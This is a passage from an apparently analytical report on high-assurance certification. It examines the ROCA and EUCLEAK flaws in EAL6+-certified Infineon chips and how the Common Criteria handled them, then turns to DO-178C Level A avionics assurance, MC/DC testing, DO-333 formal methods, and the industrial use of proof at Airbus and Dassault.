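Young attributes the high cost to a small market, complex work and the need for skilled staff. Going from EAL2 to EAL4 roughly triples or quadruples the price, but there is no sound way to extrapolate from that to EAL7. The price also depends on the product, and evaluators might need less time for a diode at EAL7 than for a large operating system at EAL4. A vendor seeking one of the top levels must also pay for the formal models, whether its own staff or a firm like Confiware writes them.

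The documents for the Fox diode, a device without software, give a rough idea of how long certification takes. Its developers sent the security target to the laboratory on 4 January 2023 and received the certificate eight and a half months later, on 19 September. The Dutch scheme had already certified the product in 2018, and this renewal covered only minor changes to its documents, some mechanical parts and some electronics that do not affect security. The certification report is inconsistent about whether earlier work helped. According to its summary, the evaluators reused previous results, but according to a later section, they reused none.

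## Security flaws found in highly certified products

Infineon, a German maker of security chips, held EAL6+ certificates for chips with two serious cryptographic flaws. Researchers announced the first, ROCA, in 2017 and the second, EUCLEAK, in 2024. Each let an attacker work out a chip's private key, the secret number it uses to sign messages or prove its identity. Anyone with that number can impersonate the owner of the card or device.

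| Certified product | Body | Level | Date | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software platform and chip used in Estonia's identity card | ANSSI (France) | EAL5+ | August 2013 | ROCA |
| M7892 B11 chip | BSI (Germany) | EAL6+ | November 2015 | ROCA and EUCLEAK |
| M7892 G12 chip | BSI | EAL6+ | 2015 | ROCA and EUCLEAK |
| IFX_CCI_000007h chip family | BSI | EAL6+ | 2018 | EUCLEAK |

The M7892 B11 had the full set of EAL6 evidence. According to BSI (2015), the requirements it met included a formal model of the security policy and AVA_VAN.5, the strictest grade of attack testing. The Estonian platform also met AVA_VAN.5, according to ANSSI (2013), but it was certified at EAL5, which does not require a formal model.

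### ROCA

An RSA key starts with two large secret prime numbers. The chip multiplies them and publishes the product, and the key is safe as long as nobody can recover the primes from the product. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's library used a shortcut called Fast Prime. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the method dates from 2000 and came into use about ten years later, after "thorough reviews".

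The primes that Fast Prime produced had a structure that made them easier to guess than randomly chosen primes. For example, there are 25 primes below 100, and only five of them end in 1: 11, 31, 41, 61 and 71. If a generator returned only those five, its keys would work and every number would pass a test for being prime, but an attacker who knew the pattern would have a fifth as many to try. Infineon's pattern was subtler and its primes were hundreds of digits long, but an attacker could still break a key without touching the card. Entrust (2017) put the cost for a 2048-bit key, a common size, at about $40,000 in rented computing.

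Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. By Infineon's dates, the flaw had been in use for about seven years by then. Flaherty, in *Infineon responds to encryption chip vulnerability*, reports that it affected chips made as early as 2012, which would mean five years.

The Estonian government heard about the flaw only at the start of September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with their identity cards. Janovsky and colleagues traced how the warning had failed to reach it. An affected Austrian e-health provider had sent a memo to all EU members on 20 June, naming two smart-card products and the company that assembled them, but not Infineon. The certificates of those products referred to two Infineon chips, as did more than 100 other certificates. The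 certificate for Estonia's card was not among them, because the card used a different Infineon chip with the same faulty library. In November, state officials still had no evidence of identity theft, according to *ROCA* (2017).

BSI renewed the EAL6+ certificate for the M7892 B11 on 5 September 2017, seven months after Infineon learned of the flaw and about a month before the public did. The renewed certificate, BSI (2017), still listed the vulnerable version of the RSA library, 1.02.013. BSI requires certificate holders to report vulnerabilities immediately, so it should have known of the flaw by then. It may have excluded the faulty key generation from the renewed certificate, but the list of libraries would not show that. A further renewal, BSI (2020), listed a newer version of the library beside the old one. The 2015 certificate apparently ran its full five years, since sec-certs' *Infineon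 Security Controller M7892 B11* gives November 2020 as its end date.

#### Where the flaw lay

Infineon says that BSI certified Fast Prime as part of the RSA library and that nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification. But BSI's 2017 report states that its vulnerability assessment excluded ratings of cryptographic algorithms that can be used for encryption, and of the developer's implementation of them. RSA can be used for encryption, so the exclusion appears to cover it. BSI therefore probably had not rated the library's resistance to attack, even though the library was part of the certified product. A buyer who saw the RSA library named in the title of an EAL6+ certificate could easily have assumed that BSI had.

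The formal model would not have helped. A policy model can show that no unauthorised program reads a key from memory, but a ROCA attacker calculates the private key from the public key. Even a code proof could have missed the flaw. An obvious specification for key generation is "return two different primes of the required length", and Fast Prime satisfied it. The specification would also have needed a rule about how unpredictable the primes must be, and its writer would have had to doubt the shortcut to include one. Statistical tests were more likely to catch the flaw because it left a pattern in the public keys. After the announcement, people could check whether a key was affected without opening the chip or seeing its code.

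### EUCLEAK

EUCLEAK concerned a different kind of signature, ECDSA, which uses elliptic curves. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number and calculates its modular inverse. Multiplying the two numbers and dividing the result by a fixed number leaves a remainder of 1. Infineon's library calculated the inverse with Euclid's algorithm, a series of divisions whose duration depended on the secret number.

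If the arithmetic wraps around at 101, inverting 50 takes two divisions and inverting 62 takes seven. Both answers are correct, but someone who can time the chip learns which kind of number it was inverting. This is a side channel, a leak of secret information through the chip's physical behaviour, here its timing and electromagnetic emissions. Infineon had anticipated this and disguised the secret by multiplying it by a random number before the inversion, but the random number was too short. Infineon fixed the flaw by using a longer one.

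*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people plug in to log in to websites. Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, needed a few minutes of measurements on an opened device, then about a day of computing. As far as Roche could tell, every version of Infineon's library had the flaw. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes the consultancy NCC Group's later work to reproduce the attack.

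According to Roche, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 evaluations. Roche's appendix lists 83 certificates, plus 27 maintenance updates, and Germany issued all but two of them. Many of the evaluations were renewals that reused earlier results, so they were not 80 independent examinations of the code. TÜV Informationstechnik, a German laboratory, carried out the M7892 B11 evaluations of 2015 and 2017 and a 2025 evaluation of another affected product. An early mistaken judgement could have passed from one evaluation to the next.

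The affected products included Infineon's trusted platform modules (TPMs), chips that protect a computer's keys and check its software at start-up. BSI rates the SLB9672 module at EAL4+, with attack testing one grade below that of the EAL6+ chips. Evaluators missed the same error at both levels, and the additional requirements of EAL6, including the formal policy model, did not help them find it.

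Unlike ROCA, EUCLEAK seems to have been in the part of the product that was tested. ECDSA signs data rather than encrypting it, so BSI's exclusion for encryption does not obviously apply, and laboratories testing at AVA_VAN.5 are supposed to attack chips by physical means. A policy model usually treats an operation such as signing a message as a single step with no duration, so it cannot represent a timing leak. An engineer could try to prove that the number of steps in the code never depends on the secret, but EAL6 does not require that proof, and the proof would not cover the chip's power use and emissions. On LOCK, too, formal work was best at finding the kind of flaw it targeted.

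#### What happened to the certificates

Roche informed Infineon and the French and German authorities in April 2024, and Infineon had a working patch by late July. Infineon offered Roche a patched chip to test, but Roche declined because it would be hard to confirm the fix without the source code. Roche left the check to the evaluation laboratory's staff, who had missed the flaw but had access to the code.

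BSI then issued three new certificates for TPMs with patched firmware, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. One of them, BSI (2024), covers firmware version 15.24 of the SLB9672. BSI also renewed the certificate for the older versions, 15.20 to 15.23, which are all on Roche's list of vulnerable products and whose hardware and software had not changed (BSI, 2025). Without naming EUCLEAK, BSI explained that "recently acquired new knowledge" required a narrower scope. The renewed certificate covers only the function for installing an update and no longer includes conformance to the standard protection profile for TPMs.

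This is sensible because owners need a trustworthy way to install the patch. But the vulnerable firmware still has an EAL4+ certificate, valid until July 2028, and a buyer who reads only the product name and the level would not notice that the certificate no longer covers most of the product's functions. The M7892 B11 may be a similar case. BSI renewed its EAL6+ certificate on 7 November 2024, two months after Roche's announcement. The entry in sec-certs still lists version 1.02.013 of the elliptic-curve library, but the library's name does not show which of its functions the certificate covers.

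### Minerva and TPM-Fail

Researchers had already found timing leaks in the ECDSA signatures of other companies' certified chips. The smart card vulnerable to Minerva was the Athena IDProtect, which used a certified cryptographic library from Atmel. Janovsky and colleagues explain that the library's security target described two sets of elliptic-curve functions, one secure and one fast, and that the fast set had no protection against some side-channel attacks. The card's developer had probably used the fast set by mistake. If so, the library behaved as its certificate described, and the error was in how one certified product used another.

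TPM-Fail affected a module from STMicroelectronics. Its discoverers named one vulnerable certificate, while Janovsky and colleagues found six that matched the vulnerable firmware versions.

### How a flaw spreads between certificates

Minerva and ROCA spread because certified products build on one another. In a composite evaluation, the laboratory relies on the chip's existing certificate, which saves work but passes on the chip's flaws.

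Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, mapped these links among the 5,394 products certified by November 2023. They searched each product's documents for the numbers of other certificates, then trained a program to tell whether a reference meant a shared component or merely an earlier version. The program was right about 90 percent of the time. They found that:

- 62 percent of smart-card products shared components with another certified product, compared with 3 percent of products unrelated to smart cards.
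- Ten chips lay beneath 23 percent of all smart-card products with valid certificates.
- The product with the widest reach was an Infineon chip with the ROCA library, on which 77 others directly or indirectly depended.

Chips with a wider reach also tended to have higher assurance levels, though the correlation was weak (0.23). The products with the strictest evaluations are therefore often those whose failure would do the most damage. To estimate that damage, the researchers examined 14 groups of linked products by hand. On average, a critical flaw in the most widely used product could spread to about 70 percent of its group. The figure for a particular flaw may be lower, because a card may never call the faulty function.

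German and Dutch rules call for re-evaluating the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months. In the Netherlands, 1 percent of composite products broke this rule, compared with 23 percent in Germany. Stricter enforcement would help against newly published attacks, but it would not necessarily have exposed EUCLEAK, which went undetected through repeated re-evaluations.

### Assurance level and later vulnerabilities

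Two cases cannot show whether highly certified products are safer on average. The earlier sec-certs study by Janovsky and colleagues investigated this by comparing certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws. Some of the researchers had helped discover ROCA. Their program matched product names and versions in the two sources, linking 3,114 vulnerabilities to 362 certified products. In a manual check of 100 certificates, 89 percent of the matches were correct.

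The researchers then calculated rank correlations using the vulnerabilities that became public while a certificate was valid. A value of −1 would mean that a higher requirement always went with fewer or milder vulnerabilities, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
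| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Configuration management (control of versions and changes) | −0.08 | −0.35 |

A product's EAL therefore barely predicts how many vulnerabilities people will find in it, but products with a higher EAL tend to have somewhat less severe ones. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong, which seems overstated, since a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in severity rankings. The correlation also doesn't show that evaluation made the products safer. Careful record-keeping correlates with severity as strongly as attack testing does, which would make sense if well-organised companies both write better code and seek higher grades.

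The study cannot show whether requiring a proof reduces vulnerabilities. The researchers left smart cards out of these calculations because the database linked only two flaws to them: ROCA, with 16 certificates, and a leak in the chip of Google's Titan security key, with 7. Smart-card makers do not generally report flaws to the database. Most EAL6 products appear to be smart-card chips, so the correlations mainly describe other products at lower levels. Only nine individual requirements had enough data to test, and the formal policy model was not among them.

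The database has other weaknesses as a measure of security. As with GEMSOS and INTEGRITY-178B, a clean record may only mean that few people have examined the product. The matching also counts flaws in parts of a product that its certificate doesn't cover, and some certificates leave out a lot. One network camera was certified on the assumption that attackers could not connect any device to its local network. The database's severity scores can also mislead. It gives ROCA 5.9 out of 10, according to SUSE, although the flaw affected a country's identity cards.

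### The certifiers' reply

BSI's certificates offer no warranty and, as with the Arbit diode, confirm a product's assurance only "at the date of certification", because attack methods improve. Infineon similarly attributed the ROCA attack to "new advanced mathematical methods". This defence is partly convincing for EUCLEAK. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this form of Euclid's algorithm, and a 2020 paper had described it as considered safe. But researchers had already attacked a close variant, and Infineon had tried to disguise the secret, so its engineers knew the calculation needed protection.

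A second argument in defence of these certifications is that the attacks are difficult or expensive. Attack testing aims to show that a product can resist people with a given amount of time, skill and equipment. EUCLEAK requires physical access, expensive instruments and expert knowledge. Roche advises owners of vulnerable devices to keep using them because they still protect against phishing, which is good advice for most people. But the difficulty of the attack is a weak defence of an AVA_VAN.5 rating, which is meant to cover skilled and well-equipped attackers. An intelligence service could easily afford ROCA's $40,000 per key, although that price would deter an ordinary thief.

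A BSI spokesperson told heise online that owners could update some affected products and might have to handle others through "risk management", which can mean accepting the flaw or limiting how they use the product. YubiKey owners cannot install new firmware, so devices sold before May 2024 remain vulnerable. Certification can complicate the decision to install a patch, because the certificate covers only the old version. BSI advises users to ask the vendor for a new certificate and to decide for themselves what to do in the meantime.

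In its 2025 report, BSI also reserves the right to revoke a certificate if an exploitable vulnerability becomes known. The validity terms of its 2015 and 2017 reports do not include this clause.

Certifiers could be more open about how they handle known flaws. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 maintenance updates for products with vulnerabilities that became public after certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off. In several others, the vulnerability was declared outside the certificate's scope, for reasons given in a report that is not public.

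## How Level A avionics software is assured

Level A, unlike EAL6, does not require formal proof. Developers meet its requirements with documents, reviews and tests, although Airbus was replacing some tests with proofs of the A380's code before DO-333 appeared in 2011.

### How hazards set the level

Before building an aircraft system, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, listing how each function could fail and how badly each failure could harm the aircraft and the people on board. According to LDRA's *DO-178C demystified*, the separate standard ARP4754B governs this step. A fault in software that moves the elevators could crash the aircraft, so that software would be Level A. If a fault in the reading lights had no effect on safety, their software would be Level E, for which DO-178C sets no objectives.

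Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* pairs Level A with a failure rate of at most one in a billion, measured per flight hour. One aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours, so nobody can demonstrate this rate by running the software. DO-178C relies instead on evidence about how the software was developed and checked.

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set out the reasoning behind the standard as an explicit argument. It found that the standard draws a conclusion about safety from premises that concern only correctness. This works if the requirements given to the software team already include everything needed for safety. If a requirement is dangerous, the team can implement it correctly and meet every objective. The standard also cannot correct a hazard assessment that assigns too low a level.

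### The 71 objectives

The standard sets 71 objectives for Level A. *Study on Technical Focuses and Sampling Coverage Strategy of Airborne Software Reviews* (Sun, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) classes 43 of them as verification, which means checking each product of development against the one before it. The other 28 cover planning, development, version control, quality assurance and dealings with the regulator.

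| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence (Sun and colleagues / Rapita Systems) | Structural test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 31 / 33 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 19 / 21 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 / 8 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 / 5 | None |
| E | None | 0 | 0 / 0 | None |

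Level A has only two more objectives than Level B. One is the stricter test coverage in the last column, and the other is a check on any code that the compiler adds. The two sources give different counts of the objectives that need independence, but in both the count is 12 higher for Level A than for Level B.

Independence means that someone other than the developer of an item checks it. For example, the programmer who wrote a routine cannot write the tests of its detailed requirements. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* adds that the checker can work for the same company and even the same manager, and that a suitable tool can sometimes replace the checker. This separation is weaker than in the Common Criteria, where an outside laboratory examines the product.

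Regulators or their delegates usually review a project four times: after planning, during development, during verification and at the end. They cannot read everything, so they take samples. Sun and colleagues recommend tracing individual requirements down to the code and back.

Reviewers can do this because the standard demands *traceability*. Suppose an airliner must not deploy its thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing, while it is in the air. The developers would record a chain like this:

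- **System requirement:** the reversers must not deploy in flight.
- **High-level requirement:** the software deploys the reversers only if the pilot has pulled the lever and the aircraft is on the ground.
- **Low-level requirement:** set *deploy* to true if *lever* is true and either *weight on wheels* or *wheels spinning* is true.
- **Source code:** the line that calculates *deploy*.

Developers must trace every requirement to code and every piece of code back to a requirement. If a reviewer finds a line that deploys the thrust reversers during a maintenance test, and no requirement calls for it, the developers must add the missing requirement or remove the line.

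The standard leaves the method to developers, who can choose their own programming language, tools and order of work if they produce the evidence. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) calls the standard an assurance framework rather than a prescriptive process model, and adapts it to Scrum, a method of developing software in short cycles.

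Holloway and Graydon often could not find the reason for an objective in the standard or its supporting documents. The committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less on why. This makes it harder to judge whether a proof can adequately replace a test, because people may disagree about what the test was for.

### Test coverage, worked through

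Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests run. Untested code can reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. At Level A the measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For every decision in the program, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

The reverser decision has three conditions:

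*deploy = lever and (weight on wheels or wheels spinning)*

There are eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Lever | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True |
| 2 | False | True | False | False |
| 3 | True | False | False | False |
| 4 | True | False | True | True |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever and have different outcomes, which shows that the lever affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the weight on the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for the spinning wheels. Tests 1 and 2 alone would be enough for this decision at Level B, because they produce both outcomes. Test 1 alone would be enough at Level C if deploying the reversers is the only statement that depends on the decision.

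MC/DC normally needs one more test than there are conditions. In LDRA's example, a decision with six conditions has 64 combinations but needs only seven tests. The difference grows quickly because each new condition doubles the number of combinations.

The four tests can still miss a serious bug. In the C programming language, "and" takes precedence over "or", much as multiplication takes precedence over addition. If the programmer forgets the brackets, the program calculates this instead:

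*deploy = (lever and weight on wheels) or wheels spinning*

The faulty program gives the right answer in all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it too. But it would deploy the reversers during take-off, when the wheels are spinning and nobody has touched the lever. Another valid set of four tests would have caught the mistake by including a case with the wheels spinning and the lever released. A code review might also catch it. MC/DC ensures that the tests exercise each condition, but not that they expose every error in how the conditions are combined.

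A proof would cover all eight combinations. An engineer would write the formula as the routine's *contract*, a formal statement of what its outputs must be for given inputs. If the engineer put the brackets in the right place in the contract, a proof tool would fail to show that the faulty code satisfied it.

### What DO-333 changed

DO-178B, the 1992 edition, mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative, and applicants had to persuade the regulator to accept them. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, recalls that getting this acceptance was apparently "not a trivial matter" on the A380. Joyce belonged to the group that drafted the supplement, along with engineers from Airbus, Dassault Aviation and Rockwell Collins and officials from the FAA and EASA. RTCA and EUROCAE, the US and European bodies behind the standard, published the supplement as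 DO-333, together with DO-178C, in December 2011.

Under DO-333, an applicant can use proof for a few objectives or as the main evidence for many, but some testing always remains. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010), written while DO-333 was still in draft, said that testing would stay the primary means of checking the finished program. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* interprets the published text more broadly, saying that proof can meet every objective for checking the finished program except the one for tests that show it works on the aircraft's hardware. AdaCore sells proof tools, so it has a commercial interest in the broader reading.

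#### Sound methods and faithful models

A formal analysis earns credit only if the applicant can justify that it is *sound*, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Under this rule, a bug-finding tool that overlooks some bugs cannot replace a test, though it can still be useful. Joyce asked what evidence of soundness an applicant should give a regulator, and noted that the makers of some formal tools do not intend them to be sound. The drafters left the question open because they wanted the supplement to suit many kinds of formal method.

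The formal model must also be a *conservative representation*, meaning that anything true of the model is also true of the real thing. Joyce gives the example of a power switch with three inputs, one of which the engineer wants to leave out of the model. If that input can turn the power on and the model ignores it, the engineer may "prove" that the power stays off when it does not. A conservative model would allow the power to come on at any time. The engineer could then prove less about the switch, but anything proved would be true.

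#### Replacing test coverage

MC/DC measures tests, so it cannot show whether a set of proofs is sufficient. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe the four activities that DO-333 puts in its place:

- **Cover each requirement.** The proof must deal with every case, and the applicant must justify its assumptions, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- **Check that the requirements are complete.** They must specify an output for every possible input.
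- **Look for unintended data flow.** No output may depend on an input that the design does not mention.
- **Look for extraneous code.** People have to do this by review or by an analysis that is not formal.

The completeness check has limits. For the reversers, it would reveal that nobody had specified what to do when the lever is pulled and the wheels are still, but it would miss that the software should also have checked the aircraft's height if no requirement mentioned height.

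These four activities are an alternative to test coverage for a whole software component. The drafters concluded that it was practical to establish coverage with proof or tests, but not a mixture. According to Joyce, an applicant who proves most of a component and tests the rest of its requirements must still meet the normal test coverage rules. That could involve almost as much testing as before. DO-333 therefore saves the most for applicants who can prove nearly all of a component, and little for those who want to start with a few proofs.

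#### Compiled code

Engineers usually prove properties of the source code, but the aircraft runs the object code compiled from it, so an applicant must show that those properties still hold after compilation. Moy and Ledinot explain that developers usually examine the compiler's output because of the effort needed to establish trust in the compiler itself. Level A already requires part of this work, since developers must verify any object code that they cannot trace to the source.

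Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, saw no reasonable way to show that an ordinary compiler preserves a program's meaning in every case. Moy proposed running the integration tests twice, once with run-time contract checks enabled and once without. A compiler error would probably break a contract in the first run, and a difference between the runs would show that the checks had affected the program. This gives good grounds for confidence, but because it relies on testing, the argument for the finished program is no longer a complete proof.

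CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code prescribes, addresses the problem more directly. But it cannot hold a general DO-178C certificate, because regulators accept tools only for individual projects. Each applicant would have to justify relying on CompCert's proof and deal with the steps the proof does not cover, such as linking the compiled parts into one program.

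#### Tool qualification

The same rule applies to proof tools. If a tool replaces a check and nobody verifies its results, the applicant must *qualify* the tool under another document, DO-330. The five tool qualification levels range from TQL-5, the lowest, for tools that could miss an error but not introduce one, to TQL-1, for tools that could introduce an error into Level A software. A prover doesn't need TQL-1 because it can only miss existing errors, but a code generator whose output nobody checks could need it.

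AdaCore notes that a vendor can only call its tool "qualifiable". Qualifying a tool for one aircraft makes the next qualification easier, but the next applicant may have different requirements or a different process and must qualify the tool again. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of research on a tool that searches programs for errors, calls DO-330 the biggest obstacle to using the tool for certification. Someone would have to maintain a qualified version for decades, and the survey suggests that this may take a company, since a research group would find it hard to commit to that.

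### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus began moving formal tools from its research projects to its software teams in 2001. According to a presentation by Airbus (2004), the company's conditions were that ordinary avionics developers could use the tools and that the new process would bring benefits early. The earlier A1 projects had depended on specialists who were very hard to hire.

The best-known result is *unit proof*, which replaced unit testing (the testing of individual routines). *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris) describes its introduction on one critical A380 application with a prover called Caveat. Airbus changed only the design phase and the unit checks in its development process.

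An engineer first writes the low-level requirements of each routine as a contract instead of prose, and records which data the routine may use. A programmer then writes the routine in C. The tool Caveat extracts the data flow from the code, and the engineer compares it with the design. Caveat then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract, and the engineer examines anything it cannot prove. When someone changes the routine, the project's software reruns the proof automatically.

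Airbus still tests how the routines work together, because it writes the high-level requirements in prose. It also tests timing and the behaviour of the hardware, and analyses the object code to confirm that the compiler has preserved the proved properties. Airbus proves that each routine meets its detailed requirements, but relies on people and tests to decide whether those requirements together produce the right behaviour. This is almost the reverse of class A1, where developers proved the design and compared the code with it by hand.

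By 2013 Airbus had used unit proof on parts of the critical software in the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Moy and Ledinot say unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even counting the additional work on object code, mainly because it made maintenance easier. They do not give hours, program sizes or the share of contracts that Caveat proved automatically, so the size of the saving is unclear.

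Airbus uses other formal tools alongside its tests:

- Astrée looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a table.
- aiT calculates the longest time a task can take.
- StackAnalyzer calculates the most memory a task can need for its temporary data.

Engineers can use these tools to answer questions that testing handles badly, since a tester can rarely be sure of having found the slowest possible run. But Airbus does not treat them as a substitute for tests, so citing them as examples of proof replacing testing would overstate what the company has done.

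Airbus later planned to extend the approach. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) reported that the techniques were ready for large-scale use. The company was revising all its design and verification processes so that engineers would write every design document in a language with precisely defined rules. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering*, a 2019 presentation by Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, described the new process as in industrial use.

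### Dassault, Collins and NASA

Dassault Aviation has published more figures than Airbus, though its use of proof is less ambitious. Since 2004 it has experimented with formal tools on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. A separate tool generates the C code from diagrams, and Dassault analyses pieces of about 50,000 lines each. It aims to show that abnormal inputs cannot violate a few hundred assertions, most of which are that a value stays within a certain range.

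Dassault's main technique, abstract interpretation, calculates the range of values each variable could take. Suppose *x* lies between −10 and 10 and the program takes the square root of *x* × *x* + 1. A simple tool that treats the two factors as unrelated would calculate that *x* × *x* could be as low as −100 and warn about the square root of a negative number. An engineer can remove this false alarm by adding the assertion that a square is never negative, which the tool must also prove.

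This technique proved about 85 percent of Dassault's assertions. The rest needed deductive proof, the kind of reasoning Caveat uses. An expert took roughly one person-month to set up the analysis and add the necessary assertions. Control engineers had previously checked the ranges by hand, which also took about a person-month but had to be repeated for every release. The technique therefore saved Dassault about one person-month on each release after the first, until a major design change required more expert work.

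According to Moy and Ledinot's article, Dassault used formal tools to replace work that engineers had done by reading and reasoning. It had never tested these internal assertions because it judged that the tests would be costly and inconclusive. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) therefore overstates the change when it cites Dassault as a company that replaced robustness testing with proof. The figures do not compare the cost of proof with the cost of testing.

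Rockwell Collins, now Collins Aerospace, used model checking, a formal method that explores every state a model can reach, to automate reviews and generate test cases for flight controls and cockpit alerts. According to *Software is infrastructure*, these systems have thousands of test cases, and writing fewer by hand can save hundreds of person-days. This is the largest quantified saving in these accounts, and the company could achieve it without asking a regulator to accept a proof in place of a test.

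NASA commissioned worked examples to make DO-333 easier to apply. Its *DO-333 Case Studies* describes three by Rockwell Collins staff, which apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same dual-channel flight guidance system. Each shows what evidence an applicant could offer for particular objectives. None was a complete certification effort, so they don't show whether a regulator would accept the result or what it would cost.

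### What Level A costs

Moy and Ledinot write that avionics projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development, a figure they took from a NASA call for research proposals. It is a maximum for software under DO-178 and does not separate Level A from the lower levels.

Level A adds more work than its 3 percent increase in objectives over Level B suggests. MC/DC applies to every decision in the program, and the 12 additional independent checks require more staff. The largest increase in work may come between Levels D and C. Sun and colleagues describe a large increase in workload from Level D, where reviewers can treat the software as a black box, to Level C, where they also look at the design and code.

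If verification consumes most of a budget, a method that replaces tests could save a great deal. The person-month Dassault saved per release is small by that standard. Airbus may have saved much more, but that claim comes from an article co-written by employees of Airbus, Dassault and AdaCore. The companies' continued investment is somewhat better evidence, since Airbus would have had little reason to expand a process that cost more than testing.

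### Why most applicants still test

In February 2017, more than five years after DO-333 was published, Moy reported that no certification project had acknowledged using it. He attributed this to a lack of agreement about how to apply DO-333, even though the committee had tried hard to explain it. Moy manages a proof tool at AdaCore, so he would have had good reason to advertise a success.

More recent sources suggest that the use of formal methods is still limited. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) finds few examples of successful formal methods deployments in safety-critical practice, despite the guidance in DO-333. ESBMC's survey says that turning a proof result into a certification package still takes "significant expert effort". Neither source gives a count of deployments. Unlike the Common Criteria bodies, which list certified products,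 aviation regulators do not publish a list of approved software and the methods used to assure it, so some companies may be using DO-333 without saying so.

EASA's guidance is another reason the use of DO-333 may understate the use of proof. It lets a company with an established DO-178B process keep that process for new software, including any formal methods EASA accepted on an earlier project, provided the company does not claim compliance with DO-178C. Airbus had unit proof accepted under DO-178B, so it may not have needed DO-333 to keep using it.

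The same guidance lets other companies keep processes that rely on testing. These companies already have trained testers, tools and a record of approvals. If they switched to proof, a regulator might reject the evidence late in a project, and the rule against mixing proof and test coverage makes it hard to reduce that risk by starting small.

Skills are a further obstacle. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018) summarises a 2013 study that interviewed 31 people in the US aerospace industry. They named education, tools and the work environment as the main barriers, and also mentioned certification. *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C* (2015) describes what a small or medium-sized company would need: a notation that engineers without a doctorate in logic could learn, training courses, mature tools and a clear explanation when a proof failed. The study applied formal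 contracts to requirements from a real avionics project but did not address soundness, coverage or tool qualification. A small company seeking credit under DO-333 would have to solve those problems too, without the research group that Airbus had.

Researchers are trying to reduce this work. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* presents a tool that checks whether generated C code matches its specification. The tool can now print a plain description beside the formula for each step of the proof, and engineers can arrange the steps in a diagram for a certifier to follow. This would help an applicant explain a proof, but the applicant would still have to qualify the tool and persuade the regulator to accept the result.

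## Failures of aircraft software developed to high assurance levels

Defenders of DO-178C cite the safety record of airliners as evidence that its focus on correctness works. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, made the broadest version of this claim in a revised version of his 2011 paper *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, writing that "no crash in passenger service has been ascribed to software error". He was referring to airline flights operated to North American or Western European standards, and he acknowledged lesser accidents and incidents.

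Daniels and Tudor (2022) write in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to DO-178B or DO-178C software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. Tudor's company sells formal verification tools.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, between the dates of these two statements. Rushby's claim no longer holds if "software error" includes software that followed a dangerous requirement. He probably meant to include it, since the same paper attributes essentially all flight software failures to improper requirements. The narrower claim still holds after the 737 MAX crashes and the three other cases below, but only because it excludes the kind of error that has contributed to most software-related crashes.

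### Three kinds of error

- **Wrong requirement.** The program does what its specification demands, but the specification is unsafe. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software waited for weight on both main landing gear legs before deploying the spoilers and thrust reversers.
- **Wrong implementation.** The program departs from its specification, as when a programmer leaves the brackets out of the thrust reverser formula.
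- **Environment outside the assumptions.** The aircraft meets conditions that the designers did not allow for, such as a new kind of sensor failure or radiation that alters a value in memory.

A code proof targets implementation errors. Rushby calls software *correct* if it meets its requirements and *perfect* if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfect software meets the requirements its developers should have written, whether or not they did.

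| Case | Assurance level | Did the code meet its specification? | Main error | Would a code proof have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Level C | Apparently | Wrong requirement | No |
| Qantas flight 72 | Level 1 of DO-178A, later Level A | Apparently | Requirement that overlooked a sensor failure | No |
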